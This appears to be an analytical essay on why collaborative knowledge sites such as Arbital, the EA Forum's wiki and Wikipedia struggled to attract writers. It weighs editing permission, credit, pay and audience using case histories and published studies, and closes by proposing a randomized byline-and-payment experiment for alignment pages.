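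Two more people joined the team in 2016, and it turned to mathematics because it feared that a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never be widely accepted. Friends and acquaintances liked the idea of intuitive explanations of mathematics. Andreev was slow to realise that they all wanted to read these explanations but almost none of them would spend time writing them, even if they could.

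The team held a writing party and built a small community in a chat channel. At its height, about a dozen regular users wrote a few pages every week. Andreev remembered 50 to 200 readers a day, or at most about 17 for each regular writer, and most of them arrived from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem.

Arbital's showpieces were a new guide to Bayes' rule by Yudkowsky and a guide to logarithms by Nate Soares. Many people loved the Bayes guide, but Andreev couldn't tell whether they were responding to Arbital's format or to Yudkowsky's prose. The team hoped to publish such guides often enough to attract a following, but the guides took a very long time to write, and few people who could write that well would do it for free.

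Arbital raised $300,000 from about nine investors in August 2016. Soon afterwards the team gave up on explanations and went straight to discussion, hoping that people would blog on the site and vote on each other's claims. Some rationalist bloggers offered mild support. After a month away with burnout in early 2017, Andreev concluded that discussion had the same problem as mathematics, because almost nobody would work on the better online debates that almost everyone wanted.

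Andreev's two colleagues wanted to keep working on discussion, and they left when he did not. He spent the rest of 2017 working on a blogging site for mathematicians, reasoning that people will readily do on a new site what they already do elsewhere. More than 100 mathematics bloggers received an email about it, and a good number were enthusiastic, but Andreev burned out again before finishing the software.

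### Why so few people wrote

Andreev thought the team should have spent less time on features and more on finding users. The site needed to attract writers and readers at the same time, because writers wanted an audience and readers wanted good pages. Andreev suggested the team could have persuaded established bloggers to move to Arbital and bring their readers, or moved an existing research forum there. But nobody on the team had experience recruiting users or much liked doing it.

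Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had designed a solution to the incentive problem from the start, but the team had not built it in time. He said he had never expected the versions the team did build to attract many users, and had told them so. The order of the plan partly supports him. Karma came last, and the team changed direction while still working on explanations, so Arbital never tested whether rewards would bring in writers. His diagnosis is hard to assess without knowing what the rewards would have been.

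Qiaochu Yuan was one of the people the team asked to write mathematics pages for Arbital. Yuan promised to think about it but made only a few minor edits, despite finding it almost too easy to write answers on Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. There, the person asking supplies the topic and often thanks Yuan for the answer, and Yuan can aim the explanation at whatever has confused them. On Arbital, Yuan would have had to choose a topic without knowing who would read the page, and expected little credit for helping readers.

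Yuan also disliked Arbital's plan to fit its pages together into sequences. Anyone who wrote only a few of the pages would depend on other people's pages being clear, and might have to present the subject in a way they thought was worse than their own. Writing the whole sequence would mean remembering what each earlier page had taught while imagining many kinds of readers. Yuan would have found it easier to explain logarithms to one person at a time.

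Other research suggests that credit motivates people to contribute to this kind of site. In *Participation in an Online Mathematics Community*, Tausczik and Pennebaker studied MathOverflow, where researchers ask and answer questions about advanced mathematics. They surveyed users and examined their posting records, and concluded from users' behaviour that building a reputation was an important incentive.

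A commenter named Jan, who had been the seventh registered user of the Czech Wikipedia and had helped build its community, thought that Arbital's team had barely considered what motivates editors. Jan said that a dedicated community wrote Wikipedia, with its own hierarchy, social rewards and chances to gain power, and called the idea that a random crowd of visitors wrote it "complete nonsense". Much of Jan's early work was translating rules and setting up ways to give feedback and settle disputes. In Jan's view, altruism helped, but working with others, seeing them improve an edit, and sometimes arguing with them kept people going from day to day.

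Andreev broadly agreed with Jan, but answered that Eric Bruylant, who had experience with Wikipedia's community, had done some of this work part-time for Arbital.

These accounts overlap more than they conflict. More readers would have given Yuan an audience, and more writers would have formed the community that Jan described. None of the four accounts cites the rules about who could edit as a cause. That is fairly good evidence that the rules weren't the problem in the mathematics section, where the public had been invited to write pages. It is weaker evidence about the alignment pages, which outsiders could hardly edit in the early months.

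The fate of Google's Knol also fits Jan's account. Google launched it in July 2008 to offer more credible articles than those of anonymous Wikipedians. Six months later, Gwern's *Wikipedia & Knol* pronounced it dead. If the main thing Wikipedia lacked was credit for named authors, a company with Google's reach should have been able to attract writers by offering it.

### Who wrote the EA Forum's wiki

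The EA Forum's wiki started with two advantages over Arbital. People already visited the forum every day, and a grant paid for a lead editor, Pablo Stafforini. *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* had attributed the failure of earlier wikis partly to the difficulty of finding enough volunteers. The hope was that enough of the forum's visitors would volunteer.

In *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (2021), Nuño Sempere checked whether they had. He did the work for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which later launched the Longterm Wiki. Max Daniel and Stafforini, whose own job was under review, commissioned the evaluation and read it before publication. But Sempere had started out sceptical of the wiki, and he used the forum's traffic data.

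By September 2021, the wiki had about 115,000 words:

| Who supplied the text | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stafforini, the paid lead | 65,000 | 57% |
| Imported from EA Concepts, an earlier project | 32,000 | 28% |
| Volunteers | 18,000 | 16% |

Excluding imported text, volunteers wrote about 22% of the new words, and even this contribution came from very few people. The forum held an editing festival to encourage more users to take part, and Sempere listed how many wiki edits its participants had made. Stafforini had made 2,142 and Michael Aird, a researcher, had made 734, which together were about 91% of the edits on the list. Another 34 people had made 299 between them, and more than 100 had made none.

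An edit can be anything from a comma to a new article. The list covered only the festival's participants, though Sempere did not expect including other users to change the result much. The festival got people to tag posts, but it mostly failed to get them to write or edit articles after it ended.

This may be partly because the forum competes with its own wiki for writers. Sempere noted that less experienced users could write posts and comments instead, with similar benefits to themselves and the movement. Posts also carry their author's name and get replies. One forum user had edited the Lithuanian Wikipedia but felt no urge to edit a small wiki on charitable priorities. Editors on the Lithuanian site could see how many people read their pages, gave each other awards, and competed to have an article featured on the front page. On the small wiki, the user expected no feedback and thought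 nobody would notice who had written what.

Even Stafforini seems to have needed some of this encouragement. He usually worked 35 hours a week, but had fallen to about 20 in the months before the evaluation. Sempere attributed the drop to low motivation, perhaps burnout from feeling that people did not appreciate the wiki. By then the forum let users vote on wiki edits. Stafforini had expected this to increase engagement and was surprised that it did not seem to.

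The wiki received $51,200 in grants. A little over half of the second and larger grant paid Stafforini's salary, and the rest went towards a research assistant. Dividing the full $51,200 by the 65,000 words Stafforini wrote gives about 79 cents a word. Sempere's comparison with commercial writing rates suggested that this was good value.

Readers were harder to attract. They viewed the wiki's pages about 65,000 times between October 2020 and October 2021 and spent about 1,800 hours there, or about 1,000 by a separate estimate. Judging by his schedule, Stafforini worked on the wiki for between 1,040 and 1,800 hours a year, about as long as all its readers combined spent on it. He was an experienced member of the movement, and Sempere thought most of the readers were more junior. If an hour of Stafforini's time was worth more than an hour of theirs, the wiki looked like a poor use of it.

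Sempere recognised that time spent on a page is a weak measure of its value, because a good reference work saves people time. One commenter described spending 20 seconds on a wiki page and then ten minutes on the posts it listed. A page like that could be very useful while adding little to the time recorded.

Sempere concluded that the wiki was probably worth funding, but that Stafforini might find something more ambitious to do. Earlier wikis had failed, so immediate success would have been surprising. It might take a few more years to tell whether this one had worked. Sempere also found no strong desire among forum users to edit a wiki.

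A commenter suggested that the lists of posts were the valuable part and that detailed articles might not be worth writing. Stafforini replied that others had said the same, including in a recent survey. He had so far put breadth before depth, but one or two dozen articles were long enough for readers to judge whether the text added anything. He thought the answer could affect whether the wiki should pay contributors at all.

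Stafforini's funders extended his grant, but with more emphasis on experiments and less on writing articles. After more than a year of running the open wiki as its most prolific editor, he began exploring an encyclopedia of effective altruism modeled on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with named experts commissioned to write the main articles. He was unsure whether the wiki should continue beside it or become part of it.

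The forum's staff later looked for other wiki editors in *Help with the Forum; wiki editing, giving feedback, moderation, and more*. They welcomed volunteers but suggested paying contractors about $30 an hour. At that rate, the earlier grants would have paid for about 1,700 hours, or most of a year's work at Stafforini's usual pace. By 2023, the forum's moderators were helping with the wiki alongside their other duties, according to Lizka in *How much is spent, total, on the EA forum each year?*.

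When the wiki launched, Stafforini guessed that he had a 65% chance of either working on it full-time for at least five more years or finding a suitable replacement. He now works at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The wiki still exists, but its audience has been less steady than its founders hoped. According to *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, use of the forum fell throughout 2024 before steadying, and the team that runs the forum was devoting a smaller share of its resources to it.

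### Wikipedia's volunteers

Wikipedia's origins offer the best case for opening pages to everyone. Its predecessor, Nupedia, relied on expert review and finished only a couple of dozen articles. Wikipedia let people post unedited drafts and soon had thousands. In *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia, Part II*, Larry Sanger, who worked on both, says openness made it easy for newcomers to start. But he also credits Wikipedia's growth to the open licence, the neutrality rule, a core of good people from Nupedia, and the increasing number of visitors from Google. Wikipedia might have grown much more slowly without that core or those visitors, even with open pages.

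Wikipedia's later history shows that a site can stay open to all editors and still lose writers. *Who Killed Wikipedia* reports that the number of people making more than 100 changes a month to the English edition fell from more than 4,700 in early 2007 to about 3,000, a drop of over a third. This happened even though more people and internet services depended on the site than ever, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline of Wikipedia* (2013). These counts are more than ten years old, so they don't show how many people edit Wikipedia today.

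*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) traced the decline to how Wikipedia's editors coped with rapid growth in contributions. They adopted stricter quality controls and software that helped them reject bad edits quickly. These measures protected articles but also drove away well-meaning newcomers. The rules also became harder to change, especially for newer editors.

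Their explanation distinguishes being allowed to edit from having the edit kept. A newcomer who fixes an article on AI alignment and sees the change removed within a minute may not try again, even though anyone is free to edit. Asking the regular editors first, as Sören Mindermann did, makes a quick removal less likely.

Experts are a small minority of Wikipedia's editors, and one way to recruit more is to ask them to help. In *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2020) emailed 3,974 academic economists who had each posted at least five papers in a public archive, and asked them to comment on Wikipedia articles close to their own research.

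The emails came in six versions, covering every combination of two variations. Some gave only the average number of views for a Wikipedia article, while others added that the recommended articles had more than twice as many. Some mentioned no personal benefit, some said that the articles were likely to cite the economist's work, and some also promised public acknowledgement.

In the baseline group of economists, 45% said they were willing to contribute. Rosta Farzan and Robert Kraut had previously emailed 9,532 members of a psychologists' association, asking them to review Wikipedia articles, and only 2% had responded positively. Matching each economist with suitable articles may explain part of this gap. But the two groups were in different professions and received different emails, so the gap does not measure the effect of matching alone.

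The researchers first attributed a further increase in willingness to the promise of citations and acknowledgement. The published version, *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (2023), instead reports that willingness rose from 45% to 51% when economists received a signal that an article matched their expertise. The two descriptions may be partly compatible, because telling economists that an article is likely to cite them also tells them that it concerns their subject.

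None of the emails significantly affected what the economists actually contributed. Economists did write longer and better comments when the article closely matched their research, as measured by its similarity to the abstracts of their papers. Arbital's team had also found that people could like a project without working on it. Anyone planning an alignment wiki should probably discount a survey in which researchers say they would write for it.

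The experiment still produced 1,097 comments, about one for every 3.6 economists invited. The researchers posted them on the articles' talk pages, so the economists could point out a mistake without learning Wikipedia's rules or arguing over the text. Volunteers had to decide what to do with each comment. This arrangement suits an expert who will give a wiki only half an hour, provided the wiki has enough regular editors to use the advice.

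Existing editors also contribute more when they are shown articles similar to ones they have worked on before. Chen and colleagues report an earlier study in which software that suggested such articles to Wikipedia editors led to nearly four times as many edits as random suggestions did. An email asking a corrigibility researcher whether a particular paragraph describes their result correctly will probably work better than an invitation to join a wiki.

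### Separating permission, credit, pay and audience

Most of these projects changed several things at once, which makes it hard to say which change mattered.

| Possible cause | Best evidence that it produces text | Why the evidence is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Wikipedia outgrew Nupedia | It also had a core of editors and growing traffic from Google |
| Credit | A symbolic award kept new editors active on the German Wikipedia | They had already started editing |
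| Pay | Stafforini wrote 65,000 words for the EA Forum's wiki | He also had unusual skill and liking for the work |
| Audience | Editors wrote less when a block cut the Chinese Wikipedia's readership | The block shut out fellow editors as well |

Allowing newcomers to contribute is clearly not enough to get people to write. The EA Forum's wiki and Arbital's mathematics section were both open to newcomers, and both had few writers. It is much less certain how much a site gains by loosening strict rules, because Nupedia and Wikipedia differed in too many other ways.

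Credit is the incentive that has been tested in the best experiments. Chen and colleagues report that Gallus (2016) found that a purely symbolic award on the German Wikipedia had a sizable and lasting effect on whether new editors stayed. In the economists' experiment, promised credit had no significant effect on actual contributions. One explanation is that recognition keeps people who have already begun but does little to recruit busy experts. The karma votes on the EA Forum suggest that it may also matter who gives the credit, since a volunteer may care about an award from a respected editor but hardly notice two karma points from a stranger.

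AISafety.info's fellowships and Stafforini's grants suggest that paying writers is the most dependable way to get a particular page written. It is less clear whether pay also brings in volunteers. Paid writers could in principle help a wiki get started by giving other people something to improve. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, researchers added text to a random sample of Wikipedia articles on Spanish cities and left similar articles alone. The expanded articles attracted more new content for two years, but the effect had disappeared by the third. Something similar may happen on a specialist wiki, but it would have far fewer casual readers to notice what was missing.

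The strongest evidence on how audience affects contributions comes from the Chinese government's block on the Chinese Wikipedia. Zhang and Zhu (2011) studied editors outside the block, who could still use the site. According to Chen and colleagues, these editors' contributions fell by 42.8%. Their own permission to edit had not changed, so this is much better evidence than comparing a popular wiki with an unpopular one.

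But the block probably removed fellow editors as well as readers. An overseas editor lost people who might have answered a question, improved a paragraph or started an argument, which is what Jan said kept Wikipedians going. The economists' experiment changed only what people knew about readership, and telling them an article was popular did not significantly affect their contributions. The English Wikipedia also lost active editors while its readership was growing. An active community may therefore matter more to regular editors than the number of silent readers, though none of these studies tested the two separately.

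LessWrong's staff could separate some of these causes on alignment pages. Suppose they chose 200 short, neglected pages and found a suitable writer for each. They could promise half the writers a byline, offer $100 to half the people in each group, and send everyone an equally specific request:

| | No payment | $100 |
|---|---|---|
| No byline | 50 writers | 50 writers |
| Byline | 50 writers | 50 writers |

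After two months, reviewers who did not know which offer each writer had received could judge how much the pages had improved. With only 50 people in each group, small effects would be hard to detect. The staff would also have to check again a year later, because a writer who finishes one page for $100 may never update it.
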